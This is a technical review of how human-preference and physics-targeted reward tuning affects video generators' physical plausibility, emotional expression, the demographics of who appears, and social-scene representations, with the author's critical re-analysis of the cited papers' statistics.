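*Physion-Eval* (2026) reports that untrained viewers reliably detect physical errors when they look for them, and that 83.3 percent of third-person and 93.5 percent of first-person videos from five generators contain at least one. These findings don't show that such errors decide which of two clips people prefer.

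*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of human physics ratings. It tested seven video generators on prompts for 197 actions, such as juggling, pole vaulting and bending something until it breaks. Three annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 for physical commonsense without seeing the prompt, so a video of the wrong action could still get full marks. In a separate task, annotators rated how well each video matched its prompt. The main score is the share of videos rated at least 4 on both. The best generator, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, scored 32.6 percent. Generators most often violated conservation of mass and momentum, for instance by changing the number of oranges while someone juggled.

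The physics ratings correlated at 0.09 with an aesthetic score and 0.002 with a motion score. If physics and aesthetics were jointly normal, tuning that raised the average aesthetic score by one standard deviation would raise the average physics rating by 0.09 standard deviations. Bansal and colleagues conclude that generators won't learn physics from training on aesthetics and motion alone.

That conclusion applies to their two measures, neither of which is a human preference. The aesthetic score comes from an automatic classifier and the motion score from optical flow, which tracks how far pixels move. The VisionReward data suggest that people do prefer realistic movement to some extent, but a reward model may still fail to learn this. VideoScore's correlation with the physics ratings in VideoPhy-2 was only 0.10 to 0.13, even though its training ratings included agreement with common sense.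 A model that Bansal and colleagues trained on physics ratings reached 0.37.

Physical plausibility and human preference overlap more when viewers have little else to judge. The reward model in *WorldPhy* (2026) scores the physical plausibility of robot videos. When annotators chose the video they preferred in each pair, the model predicted their choice 78 percent of the time, and 76 percent of the time for generators missing from its training data. A video of a gripper lifting a cup can go wrong mainly in how the cup moves, whereas viewers have many reasons besides physics to prefer one video of a beach sunset over another.

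### Before and after preference tuning

The most direct test would be to tune one generator on general human preferences and have people judge its physics before and after. No published study seems to have done exactly this.

The closest result to an answer is CoRe's one-point gain on the physics part of VBench-2.0, to 61.0. This is weak evidence, since CoRe's preference labels may not come from people. Also, in the same comparison by Su and colleagues, two methods for making Wan 2.1 faster scored 61.7 and 63.1 on physics, so a one-point gain could have causes other than preferences.

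*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a generator for training robots and similar systems, where physics matters a great deal. Its developers tuned it with VideoAlign's reward model and used reward scores and human votes to compare the versions before and after tuning. Neither measure isolates physics, so both could improve simply because the videos look better.

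Comparing different generators doesn't show whether preference tuning improves physics. Physics-IQ, a benchmark from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), uses films of real experiments. A generator receives the start of a film and continues it, and the score measures how closely the movement matches what really happened. The paper found that physical understanding was "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism" in the generators of the time. Scores have since risen, from 10 for the original Sora to 42 for Sora 2. But new generators also have new training data and designs, which could account for some or all of the rise.

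On Physics-IQ, a generator loses points if a block topples left when the real one toppled right, even if both are possible. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and refined 57.6 percent of its samples. The rankings of six generators before and after the audit had a Kendall correlation of 0.46, which means that about four of the fifteen pairs of generators swapped order.

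### Training on physical preferences

Several methods target physics directly. An early example is *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (December 2024), in which Furuta and colleagues tuned a generator on a vision-language model's yes-or-no feedback on videos of moving objects. According to both human and AI judges, this improved object interactions more than tuning on standard automatic scores did.

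PhysHPO, a method by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, uses real videos as the winners. Language models pick 21,000 videos whose captions describe clear physical phenomena, such as collisions, melting or refraction. The training loss then has four layers, each based on DPO:

- The instance layer compares the real video with two generated ones. One shows the same content with flawed physics, and the other comes from a prompt with some words removed.
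- The state layer compares the real video with a copy whose first and last two frames have been replaced, to teach the generator how an event should begin and end.
- The motion layer compares only the movement in the winner and loser, using structural information such as optical flow, so that colour and texture matter less.
- The semantic layer keeps the winning video and changes the caption instead.

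In the semantic layer, $c_w$ is the correct caption and $c_l$ is a version rewritten to describe the losing video. For a winning video $w$, training increases

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid c_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w\mid c_w)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid c_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w\mid c_l)}$$

Suppose the real video shows an apple splashing into wine, and the losing video shows the wine's surface staying flat. The generator learns to make the splash more likely when the caption mentions it than when the caption describes a flat surface.

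The generator CogVideoX-5B scored 39.6 on VideoPhy, the predecessor of VideoPhy-2. Plain DPO raised this to 41.3 and PhysHPO to 45.9. When Chen and colleagues removed PhysHPO's semantic layer, the score fell by 0.8. It fell another 1.5 when they also removed the motion layer, and another 1.7 when they also removed the state layer. Overall quality, as measured by VBench, rose slightly with PhysHPO, from 81.9 to 82.8. PhysHPO also did better than supervised tuning on prompts describing impossible events, such as a car driving through the ocean as if it were flying.

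The plain DPO result doesn't show what general preference tuning would achieve, because that training used the same 21,000 physics-rich videos. Plain DPO on those videos gave better physics than on the same number of randomly chosen ones, so the choice of examples matters even when the training method stays the same.

### When better physics conflicts with the prompt

*When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the small version of Wan to make two videos for each of 10,000 captions. An AI judge, which combines a vision-language model with measurements of motion and depth, then chose the video with better physics from each pair. The judge agreed with people on 75.5 percent of 1,000 pairs.

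In 51.5 percent of the pairs, the video with better physics matched the prompt less well according to an automatic score. In one such pair, that video shows a lemon sinking and bubbling convincingly, but the lemon is whole instead of a slice. About half of the pairs would conflict in this way if physics and prompt match were unrelated. The result therefore suggests almost no relationship between the two, rather than the systematic tendency to conflict that Meng and colleagues describe.

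Their method, PSDPO, gives conflicting pairs less weight. If the winner's match score is lower than the loser's by $d$, the pair's weight is $e^{-d/0.02}$, so a difference of 0.02 gives a weight of 0.37 and a difference of 0.05 gives 0.08. The first third of training leaves out conflicting pairs. The table shows the results, with physics scored on VideoPhy-2's scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | VBench total | VBench match with prompt | VideoPhy-2 physics |
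|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 83.31 | 76.65 | 3.675 |
| Supervised tuning on real physical events | 83.10 | 77.51 | 3.743 |
| The same, then plain DPO on physics labels | 82.79 | 77.01 | 3.755 |
| The same, then PSDPO | 84.13 | 78.25 | 3.775 |

Supervised tuning on 10,000 real videos produced most of the gain in physics. Plain DPO added only 0.012 points and slightly lowered the overall VBench score, while PSDPO added 0.032 and raised it. Meng and colleagues report that PSDPO doubled the score on VideoPhy-2's hard prompts, from 3.9 to 7.8 percent. If they generated one video for each of the 180 hard test prompts, that would be a rise from seven videos to fourteen.

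### Choosing the more physical clip

Selecting among finished videos shows what a generator can already do, because its weights don't change. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2 for this selection, a model that learned from video by predicting missing parts. V-JEPA 2 receives the beginning of a generated clip and predicts a numerical description of the rest. The paper's reward, WMReward, is higher when this prediction agrees with the rest of the clip. The table shows Physics-IQ scores for ordinary generation and for the best of 16 clips according to two judges.

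| Generator | Ordinary generation | Chosen by Qwen3-VL | Chosen by WMReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM | 27.8 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| MAGI-1 | 29.8 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.4 |

All four generators could already make more plausible videos than they usually did. WMReward identified these videos, while Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, did barely better than chance, and the older Qwen2.5-VL did worse than chance with every generator. Human raters also preferred videos obtained with WMReward to those from ordinary generation.

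A clip can be easy to predict simply because little in it changes. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, WMReward prefers a clip in which a cup stays rigid under a heavy load to one in which it is crushed. SPAR therefore also measures V-JEPA 2's error on still clips, made by repeating single frames of the same video, and uses the difference:

$$B = E_{\text{still}} - E_{\text{video}}$$

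Suppose clip A has an error of 0.20 and its still version 0.10, while clip B has an error of 0.25 and its still version 0.18. WMReward ranks A higher because its error is lower. SPAR subtracts each clip's error from that of its still version, so it ranks B higher, at −0.07 against −0.10. A frozen clip would score zero and beat both. That matters little when choosing among ordinary clips, but it could be a serious weakness if developers trained a generator on this difference alone. The full version of SPAR adds terms for small regions and for the direction of change.

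When choosing among three clips per prompt from the generator MiniMax-H3, SPAR scored 44.5 on Physics-IQ Verified, compared with 42.9 for WMReward and 40.6 for a random choice. On VideoPhy-2's hard prompts, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for a random choice, a difference of about five videos in 180. GPT-6 Sol judged the VideoPhy-2 videos, so these scores aren't comparable with the human ratings from 2025. The scores also depend heavily on how well the videos follow the prompt. Of the videos from a small version of Wan 2.2, 73 percent passed on physics but only 36 percent passed on matching the prompt.

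Viewers can see better physics even when the overall look doesn't change. *Proprio* (2026) has a generator score and refine its own videos. Raters found the refined version more physically plausible in about two thirds of comparisons. When both videos started from the same image, most raters had no preference on visual quality.

These results suggest that general preference tuning misses much of the possible improvement in physics. The generators can produce better physics, but how good a video looks is a poor guide to its physics, and even labels made for physics produce small gains. The argument is indirect, however, because Qwen3-VL is not a model of human preferences. A simple test would be to have VideoReward choose from the same 16 clips.

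### What a general reward does to emotion

*EmoReward* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested HunyuanVideo 1.5 on emotional scenes before and after training it with three versions of GRPO on scores from VideoReward, a general reward. The test prompts describe emotion through visible signs, such as hands clamped over a face and choked sobs.

An image-text model then compared 24 frames from each video with descriptions of eight basic emotions. A video passed if the intended emotion scored higher than its opposite, such as joy over sadness. The original generator passed on 65.5 percent of 261 prompts, and the three tuned versions on 60.5, 62.1 and 61.7 percent. All three did worse, but by only 9 to 13 videos, and each percentage has a standard error of about three points. VideoReward's overall score also fell for the version with the largest drop, so that version is a poor example of successful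 preference tuning.

Human ratings gave different results. Eighteen people rated videos for 30 prompts as bad (1), normal (2) or good (3) on how convincingly they conveyed the intended emotion. The table shows average ratings and includes one of the three GRPO versions, SAGE-GRPO, with and without the new method.

| Version | Good | Bad | Average rating | Passed the automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
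| Original generator | 43.3% | 21.9% | 2.21 | 65.5% |
| Tuned on the general reward | 53.0% | 31.5% | 2.21 | 61.7% |
| Tuned on the general reward and EmoReward | 60.0% | 15.4% | 2.45 | 67.4% |

Training on the general reward produced more good ratings and more bad ones, and the average stayed exactly the same. It seems to have made some performances more convincing and others less so. This is evidence against a general improvement in how convincing the emotion is, but it doesn't support the claim that general rewards make emotion less convincing overall.

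### How EmoReward combines the evidence

EmoReward first turns the prompt into a plan that specifies how positive and how intense the emotion should be, which facial muscles should move, what the body should do and when the expression should appear. Seven sources then score the video, including a model that judges the whole clip, detectors for facial muscles and body cues, two emotion recognition models and a measure of natural movement.

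The method combines their scores $s_k$ in a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{emo}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k\,m_k\,s_k}{\sum_k w_k\,g_k\,m_k}$$

$w_k$ is a source's starting weight. The gate $g_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the video. It is zero for a facial source when no face is visible, and it decreases when the two emotion recognition models give conflicting results. The multiplier $m_k$ comes from an earlier training run and is larger for sources that were reliable in that run.

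Suppose three sources have equal starting weights. The whole-clip judge's score is 0.6, the movement measure's is 0.8 and the facial detector's is 0.2, and their multipliers are 1.83, 1.51 and 0.78, as in the paper. With all gates fully open, the reward is 0.60. If the character has turned away, the facial score is excluded and the reward is 0.69. Training then uses the average of this reward and VideoReward's score, and GRPO updates only the generator.

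EmoReward's weakest point is how it measures reliability. It counts a source as reliable if its scores correlate with VideoReward's, but EmoReward was built because general rewards like VideoReward capture emotion poorly. The source with the largest multiplier also includes VideoReward's text alignment score. In the run that set the multipliers, the detectors for facial muscles, body cues and timing gave every video the same neutral score, so they couldn't distinguish good acting from bad. By default, one of the emotion recognition models scores how positive the emotion looks, whatever the prompt asked for.

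Adding EmoReward to the general reward nevertheless raised the pass rate on the automatic test for all three versions of GRPO. In 145 cases across the three versions, only one of the two videos passed, and in 90 of these it was the one made with EmoReward. The best version produced only five more passing videos out of 261 than the original generator. The human ratings show a clearer improvement, but Zheng and colleagues don't report whether participants knew which method had made each video. Good ratings for visual quality also rose, from 45.0 to 57.2 percent, more than those for emotion, so some viewers may have found the acting more convincing because the videos looked better.

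### Recognisable or fitting?

An expression can be easy to recognise and still wrong for the scene. If a script calls for a widow who barely holds back her tears, a video of her wailing clearly shows grief but doesn't match the script. A reward for recognisable emotion would still score that video above one in which she holds back her tears.

EmoReward tries to prevent this by setting a target intensity and giving facial and body cues slightly less weight when a prompt calls for restraint. Its automatic test can't show whether this works because it only measures whether the emotion is recognisable. The test also averages over frames, so a laugh that fades into a stare gets the same score as a stare that turns into a laugh. Human raters answered a single question covering both how convincingly the video conveyed the intended emotion and whether expression and gesture fitted its tone.

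To test separately whether an emotion is recognisable and whether it fits the scene, one group of viewers could watch the videos without the prompts and name the emotion. Another group could read the scene first and then judge whether the performance suits it. A generator that improved only with the first group would have learned to exaggerate emotion.

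## How does preference tuning change who appears in the videos?

A prompt such as "a person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen" doesn't specify the baker's gender or ethnicity, but the video has to show a particular person. Preference tuning can change which genders and ethnicities appear, even if nobody asks annotators about them.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of preference tuning on who appears, from annotators' choices through reward models to finished videos. It reports large shifts in the balance of men and women, some towards men and some towards women. Its claims about ethnicity are less well supported.

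### Measuring who appears

The evaluation, VideoBiasEval, uses 42 activities, such as baking, fishing, praying and sweeping, that earlier research linked to gender or ethnic stereotypes. For each activity, one prompt mentions only "a person". Seven others each name an ethnic group (White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Middle Eastern) but leave gender open. Each generator made ten videos per prompt, or 420 for measuring ethnicity and 2,940 for measuring gender.

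Three vision-language models labelled the main person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video, and majority votes decided the labels for the whole video. The only gender labels were "man" and "woman". On 400 videos, the video labels matched the majority label from three human annotators 99 percent of the time for gender but only 83 percent for ethnicity. A small measured change in ethnicity could therefore come from labelling errors.

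The gender score compares the number of videos showing men and women:

$$\text{gender score}=\frac{\text{men}-\text{women}}{\text{men}+\text{women}}$$

If nine of ten videos show a man and one shows a woman, the score is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A score of 0 means equal numbers, 1 means only men and −1 means only women.

### What annotators chose

The reward models HPSv2.0 and PickScore were trained on the image datasets HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, respectively. Pick-a-Pic comes from a web application where people wrote their own prompts and chose between two images (*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). HPDv2 takes its prompts from existing collections, and a single annotator judged each pair.

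Cai and colleagues looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, annotators favoured men in 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured women in 11 of 18. If each activity were a coin flip, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time for HPDv2 and 48 percent for Pick-a-Pic. The HPDv2 result is suggestive, but the Pick-a-Pic result is hardly evidence of a preference. Counting activities also ignores how strong each preference was. Some captions probably also specify a gender, in which case annotators were right to choose the matching image.

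White people make up 43 percent of the ethnicity labels in HPDv2 and 40 percent in Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for White people, but the percentages don't show whether White people appear more often in the chosen images than in the rejected ones, as a preference would require. The percentages may mostly reflect how often the image generators depicted White people.

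### What the reward models learned

To test the reward models, Cai and colleagues used the image generator FLUX to make 100 images for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. They then used the reward models to score the images against a prompt that didn't mention gender. The paper also calls this result a gender score, but here it means how many standard deviations higher the images of men scored than the images of women.

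For HPSv2.0, the difference was 0.60 in favour of men. HPSv2.1 and PickScore slightly favoured women, at −0.10 and −0.12. CLIP, the image-text model from which all three started, already favoured women at −0.07, and neither HPSv2.1 nor PickScore differed significantly from it on average. The evidence that annotators' choices shaped a reward model's gender preference is therefore good for HPSv2.0 and weak for PickScore. Nobody outside HPSv2.1's development team can check whether this happened in that model, because its training data are unpublished.

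### What happened to the videos

Cai and colleagues then used T2V-Turbo's procedure to train a fast, few-step version of VideoCrafter2 on each reward model's scores. They also built two deliberately skewed reward models from 2.94 million pairs of FLUX images. Both images in a pair showed the same activity and ethnic group, but one showed a man and the other a woman. One reward model was trained to always score the man's image higher, and the other to always score the woman's higher.

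| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference for men | Generator's gender score | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | 1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

The last column is calculated from the gender scores. These changes are far too large to be chance or labelling errors, so the choice of reward model can change who appears. The paper's conclusion that preference tuning "frequently amplifies" existing bias is too strong for gender in this experiment, since two of the three ordinary reward models greatly reduced the skew towards men. Even with the reward model built to favour women, men still appeared in about two thirds of the videos.

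Each change is in the direction of the reward model's preference, but its size doesn't match the preference's strength. HPSv2.1 had almost no measured preference, yet it moved the generator further than the reward model built to favour women, whose preference was more than seven times as strong. Part of the explanation may be that a small preference can have a large effect when training strongly optimises for reward. Under the formula for ideal preference tuning with $\beta=0.1$, scoring videos of women only about 0.18 points higher than videos of men would reduce the share of men from 90 to 61 percent. But that doesn't explain why the stronger preference had a smaller effect. The reward models may also score the generator's video frames differently from polished FLUX images, or respond to something else correlated with gender.

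The effect also depends on the training setup, so the choice of reward model is not enough to predict it. T2V-Turbo used HPSv2.1, but its gender score was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the original VideoCrafter2. Part of this rise seems to come from making the generator faster, because the fast version scored 0.80 without any reward. T2V-Turbo's second reward, which scores the whole clip, may also have counteracted HPSv2.1. InstructVideo, trained on HPSv2.0, scored 0.53 against 0.48 for its original generator, a difference small enough to be chance.

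### Are the reward models responding to attractive faces?

Attractiveness may explain some of the shift towards women. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a study of still images in which 47 people ranked sets of four faces. Participants were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, they tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked about image quality. The effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

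Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how the reward models' scores changed. Of the 40, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of four reward models, including HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). The edits may have changed other things, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in real photographs (0.35).

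ReNO leaves an image generator's weights unchanged and adjusts its starting noise to raise the reward. With HPSv2.1 as the reward and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", ReNO raised predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 300 faces made from three similar prompts, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Training a small face generator on PickScore also made its faces younger and more female.

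This is good independent support for Cai and colleagues' finding that HPSv2.1 and PickScore push towards depicting women, because it used different generators and methods. It also suggests why the push was so strong. If a reward model gives higher scores to young, conventionally attractive faces, and the generator produces such faces more often when it depicts women, the share of women will rise even if the reward model has little preference for women as such. Nobody has tested this explanation on the videos, and Cai and colleagues did not measure age.

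A video generator tuned on PickScore could show men and women in more equal numbers and still depict women in a more sexualised way. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied ReNO to full-body images of people doing everyday things such as holding a book or eating pizza. With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also found more such images after training on PickScore than after training on HPSv2, even for innocent prompts, and linked this to the many sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic.

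### Did the videos become more or less diverse?

For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues report a deviation score, which is a group's share of the videos minus the share it would have if all groups appeared equally often. With seven groups, the equal share is 1/7, or 14.3 percent, so a group that never appears should score −0.143, the lowest possible score.

The published tables contain much lower scores, such as −0.24 for Black people before tuning and −0.43 for Middle Eastern people after tuning on HPSv2.1. With a baseline of 1/7, these scores would mean a negative number of videos. In each row, the scores of the groups that appeared in that generator's videos add up to zero, as would happen if the baseline were 1 divided by the number of those groups. That baseline would be 25 percent with four groups and 50 percent with two.

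Before tuning, four groups appeared and the White score was 0.64, so the White share would be 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89. The table gives shares for the tuned versions, calculated the same way. Cai and colleagues do not report these shares.

| Version | Published White score | Groups that appeared | Recalculated White share | Diversity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.64 | 4 | 89% | 0.143 |
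| HPSv2.0 | 0.37 | 2 | 87% | 0.126 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.43 | 2 | 93% | 0.098 |
| PickScore | 0.68 | 5 | 88% | 0.147 |

A second set of tables in the paper's appendix supports this reading. The deviation scores there differ, in some cases because they are based on a different number of groups, but the same calculation gives almost identical White shares.

There is no clear evidence that tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1 changed the White share of the videos. On the recalculated shares, HPSv2.0 lowered it by two points and HPSv2.1 raised it by four. With 420 videos, each share has a margin of error of about three points, or more if the ten videos for a prompt resemble each other. The published scores suggest that both made the videos much less White, and the paper reports the drop for HPSv2.1 as statistically significant, but most of the apparent improvement comes from other groups disappearing, which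 raises the baseline. The same calculation gives a White share of 97 percent before tuning and 98 percent after for InstructVideo's generator, and 89 percent for both VideoCrafter2 and T2V-Turbo.

The diversity index avoids the problem because it has no baseline. It is the probability that two randomly chosen videos of the same activity show people from different ethnic groups, averaged over the activities. It fell most with HPSv2.1, but none of the changes was statistically significant. In the recalculation, 5 of the 420 videos generated before tuning show Black people and 7 show East Asian people. Both groups appeared in no videos after tuning on either version of HPSv2. That may be a real loss of diversity, although a dozen videos is weak evidence.

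Some of the paper's prose also conflicts with its tables. The paper says that HPSv2.1 greatly reduced the representation of Latino people, but the number it gives, −0.4352, is the change in the gender score for prompts about Latino people. It also calls the PickScore version the most equitable, but that version's diversity index was only 0.004 higher than before tuning, and about 88 percent of its videos still showed White people.

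### Conflicting evidence from still images

Abdel Magid and colleagues found a much stronger effect on ethnicity in still images. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "photo of a doctor". They then used ReNO to raise the reward and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. With HPS as the reward, 89.2 percent of the people who were not White at the start became White. The figure was 76.1 percent for ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences, and 36.2 percent for CLIP.

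Some of these changes may simply return the videos to the generator's usual output, since the researchers had to search for noise that produced anyone else. But when they lowered the reward instead of raising it, the people in the videos mostly kept their apparent race, which suggests that the reward determined the direction of the changes.

In Cai and colleagues' test, by contrast, HPSv2.0 scored White people slightly lower than other groups. Their method makes preferences look small because it converts average scores into shares. If one group scores 0.4 standard deviations below the other six, its share falls only from 14 to 10 percent, close to the share they found for White people. The two studies conflict on the direction of the preference as well as its size. The studies used different test images, and a reward model's response to a person's race may depend on lighting, clothing or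 background.

The video results are also far from what Abdel Magid and colleagues' figure would predict. If 89 percent of the people who weren't White had become White, the White share in Cai and colleagues' videos would have risen from 89 to about 99 percent. This may be partly because adjusting the noise for a single image pushes much harder towards a high score than 200 steps of training does.

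### The same person in every frame

Tuning made the person shown more consistent within a video. Cai and colleagues measured consistency as the share of frames whose label matches the label for the whole video. If 12 of 16 frames show someone labelled White and the other 4 show someone labelled Latino, the score is 0.75. The table shows how many videos had the same label in every frame.

| Version | Same ethnicity throughout | Same gender throughout |
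|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| HPSv2.0 | 70.5% | 98.3% |
| HPSv2.1 | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| PickScore | 75.6% | 94.1% |

Cai and colleagues argue that tuning makes stereotypes more persistent, because smoother videos look more natural and their bias is harder to notice. This is plausible for HPSv2.0, which also increased the share of men. But stability isn't a bias, and viewers normally want a character to remain the same person. HPSv2.1 made gender more stable while bringing the numbers of men and women closer together. The labels may also have become steadier because the faces were clearer or the people moved less, and the study doesn't separate these effects from a more consistent identity.

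### Correcting the balance

Cai and colleagues propose correcting the generator's existing bias towards men with a reward model that favours women, arguing that a neutral reward would reinforce the bias. Under the formula for ideal tuning, however, a reward unrelated to gender would leave the proportions unchanged. Their proposal is still reasonable if the aim is to change the proportions. They suggest mixing the two kinds of training pairs to find a balance, but they did not test such mixtures or whether the correction made the videos look worse. Some activities, especially sleeping, stretching and reading, were also much more sensitive than others, so a mixture that balances the average could overcorrect some activities and barely affect others.

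Mannering and colleagues instead adjust the reward score according to how attractive the face is. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the adjusted scores, but Kandinsky 6.0 Video uses HPSv3 in training, so a similar adjustment might be useful for current video generators. The adjustment requires a model that rates attractiveness, which has biases of its own.

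Both approaches need target proportions. Cai and colleagues use equal shares as a reference point, not as a claim about the real world. Equal numbers of men and women are a sensible default for most of the activities, but equal shares for the seven ethnic groups match few real populations, and a developer in Brazil might choose very different proportions from one in Japan. The choice of target matters less for measuring whether tuning changed anything.

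### Bias that was there before tuning

The video generators already showed men much more often than women before preference tuning, so tuning did not cause this bias. The training videos don't seem to have caused it either. In WebVid-10M, a large dataset used to train such generators, women slightly outnumbered men in the same activities (a gender score of −0.11). Cai and colleagues suspect that the bias came from the image generators on which the video generators were built.

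Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *FAIRT2V* that the gender skew comes from the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the generator. They measured whether CLIP's encoding of a gender-neutral prompt about an occupation was closer to its encoding of the male or the female version. In Open-Sora's videos, CEOs and doctors were mostly men and nurses and teachers mostly women, as the encodings predicted. A match across four occupations can't establish the cause, but changing the encoding during the early denoising steps also reduced the skew considerably. When a prompt specified a gender, the videos consistently showed that gender.

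Better-known and newer generators are also biased. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) found significant race and gender associations in videos made by OpenAI's Sora, and *CultureVidBench* (2026) found that seven generators favour better-represented cultures. Neither result shows how much preference tuning contributed. Cai and colleagues compared generators before and after tuning, but those generators date from 2023 and 2024 and were tuned mostly with image reward models. Reward models such as VideoReward learn from different annotators and score whole clips, so tuning with them could have a different effect on who appears in the videos.

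### Whose customs count as good video?

Preference scores can also fail to reflect whether a video portrays a culture faithfully. In *CultureScore*, Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 45 residents of nine countries rank videos set in their own country by cultural faithfulness. Residents ranked LTX-2's videos last, with an average rank of 2.39, compared with 1.66 for Veo 3.1 Fast and 1.94 for Wan 2.2, but the preference score VideoScore ranked LTX-2 first. Rani and colleagues point out that VideoScore gives a video of people shaking hands the same score as one showing the namaste greeting that the prompt asked for.

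With only three generators, the reversed order could easily be a coincidence. VideoScore is also a weak judge of newer generators in general, so its failure here may have little to do with culture. Rani and colleagues' automatic measure has problems too, since it gave Veo, the residents' favourite, the lowest average score across all the test videos. The handshake example is more informative than the rankings. If a reward model scores both greetings equally, training on its scores can't teach a generator to replace the handshake with a namaste.

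## Can human judgments teach video models to see social scenes as people do?

When raters choose the better of two videos, their choice doesn't show how alike the scenes are. Suppose a generator makes two clips, one of a couple quarrelling in a kitchen and one of the same couple making up. If both deserve a 4 out of 5, a reward model trained on such choices can give them that score whether it represents them as nearly identical (two people, same kitchen) or as opposites (hostility and affection).

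Researchers can also ask people directly which scenes are alike and use the answers to train how a video encoder represents each clip. Garcia and Isik (2025) did this in *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*. They argue that learning from preferences, as in the VideoAlign work of Liu and colleagues, improves a model's outputs but doesn't necessarily constrain how the model arranges videos internally. This is plausible, because a preference label only indicates which of two videos should rank higher. However, their experiments don't test it, because they never compare a model before and after preference tuning. Such tuning changes a model's weights, so it could also rearrange its representations.

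### Which clip is the odd one out?

The study uses 250 three-second clips of everyday activities. Its 245 participants watched three clips at a time and were told to "focus on what the people are doing and choose the odd-one-out". Each choice marks the other two clips as similar. Participants made 49,484 judgments in total, or about 200 each.

The 250 clips form 31,125 possible pairs, and each set of three clips contains three pairs. An algorithm picked the sets so that every pair appeared at least once. It needed 10,780 sets, close to the theoretical minimum of 10,375.

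The similarity of two clips is the share of times people picked the third clip as the odd one out when the two appeared together. If two clips appear together five times and people pick the third clip four times, their similarity is 0.8. Each pair received only about five judgments on average, so the individual values are imprecise.

Garcia and Isik used 200 clips for training and held out 50 for testing. The training set contains the 24,096 judgments that involve only training clips, and the test set contains the 368 that involve only held-out clips. Roughly half of all the judgments mix clips from the two groups and belong to neither set.

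### From judgments to distances

The distance $d$ between two clips is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the encoder's lists of numbers for them. It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. For an anchor clip $i$, a clip $j$ that people grouped with it and the odd one out $k$, the triplet loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\max\{0,\;d(i,j)-d(i,k)+\gamma\}$$

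The margin $\gamma$ is 0.2. Suppose clip A shows a mother comforting a crying child, clip B two friends hugging and clip C two men boxing, and a participant picks C as the odd one out. The encoder puts A at a distance of 0.50 from B and 0.40 from C, perhaps because A and C both take place indoors. The loss is 0.50 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.30. After some training the distances are 0.40 and 0.45. A is now closer to B than to C, but the loss is still 0.15 because the gap is smaller than the margin. When the distances reach 0.35 and 0.60, the gap exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero and this judgment no longer affects training.

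The triplet loss compares only three clips at a time. A second loss therefore compares the whole pattern of distances with the human pattern. It comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method that neuroscientists use to compare two systems, such as a brain and a model, by checking whether both treat the same pairs of items as similar. The loss is the negative correlation between the encoder's distances and the human ones:

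$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSA}}=-\mathrm{corr}\big(d,\;d^{\text{human}}\big)$$

The loss depends on the pattern of the distances, not their scale. If people's distances for three pairs are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, an encoder with distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 already has the lowest possible loss of −1. Garcia and Isik apply this loss six times in each pass through the data, on 24 randomly chosen clips. To save memory, they adjust the representations of only six of these clips each time, which still gives up to 123 pairs to compare.

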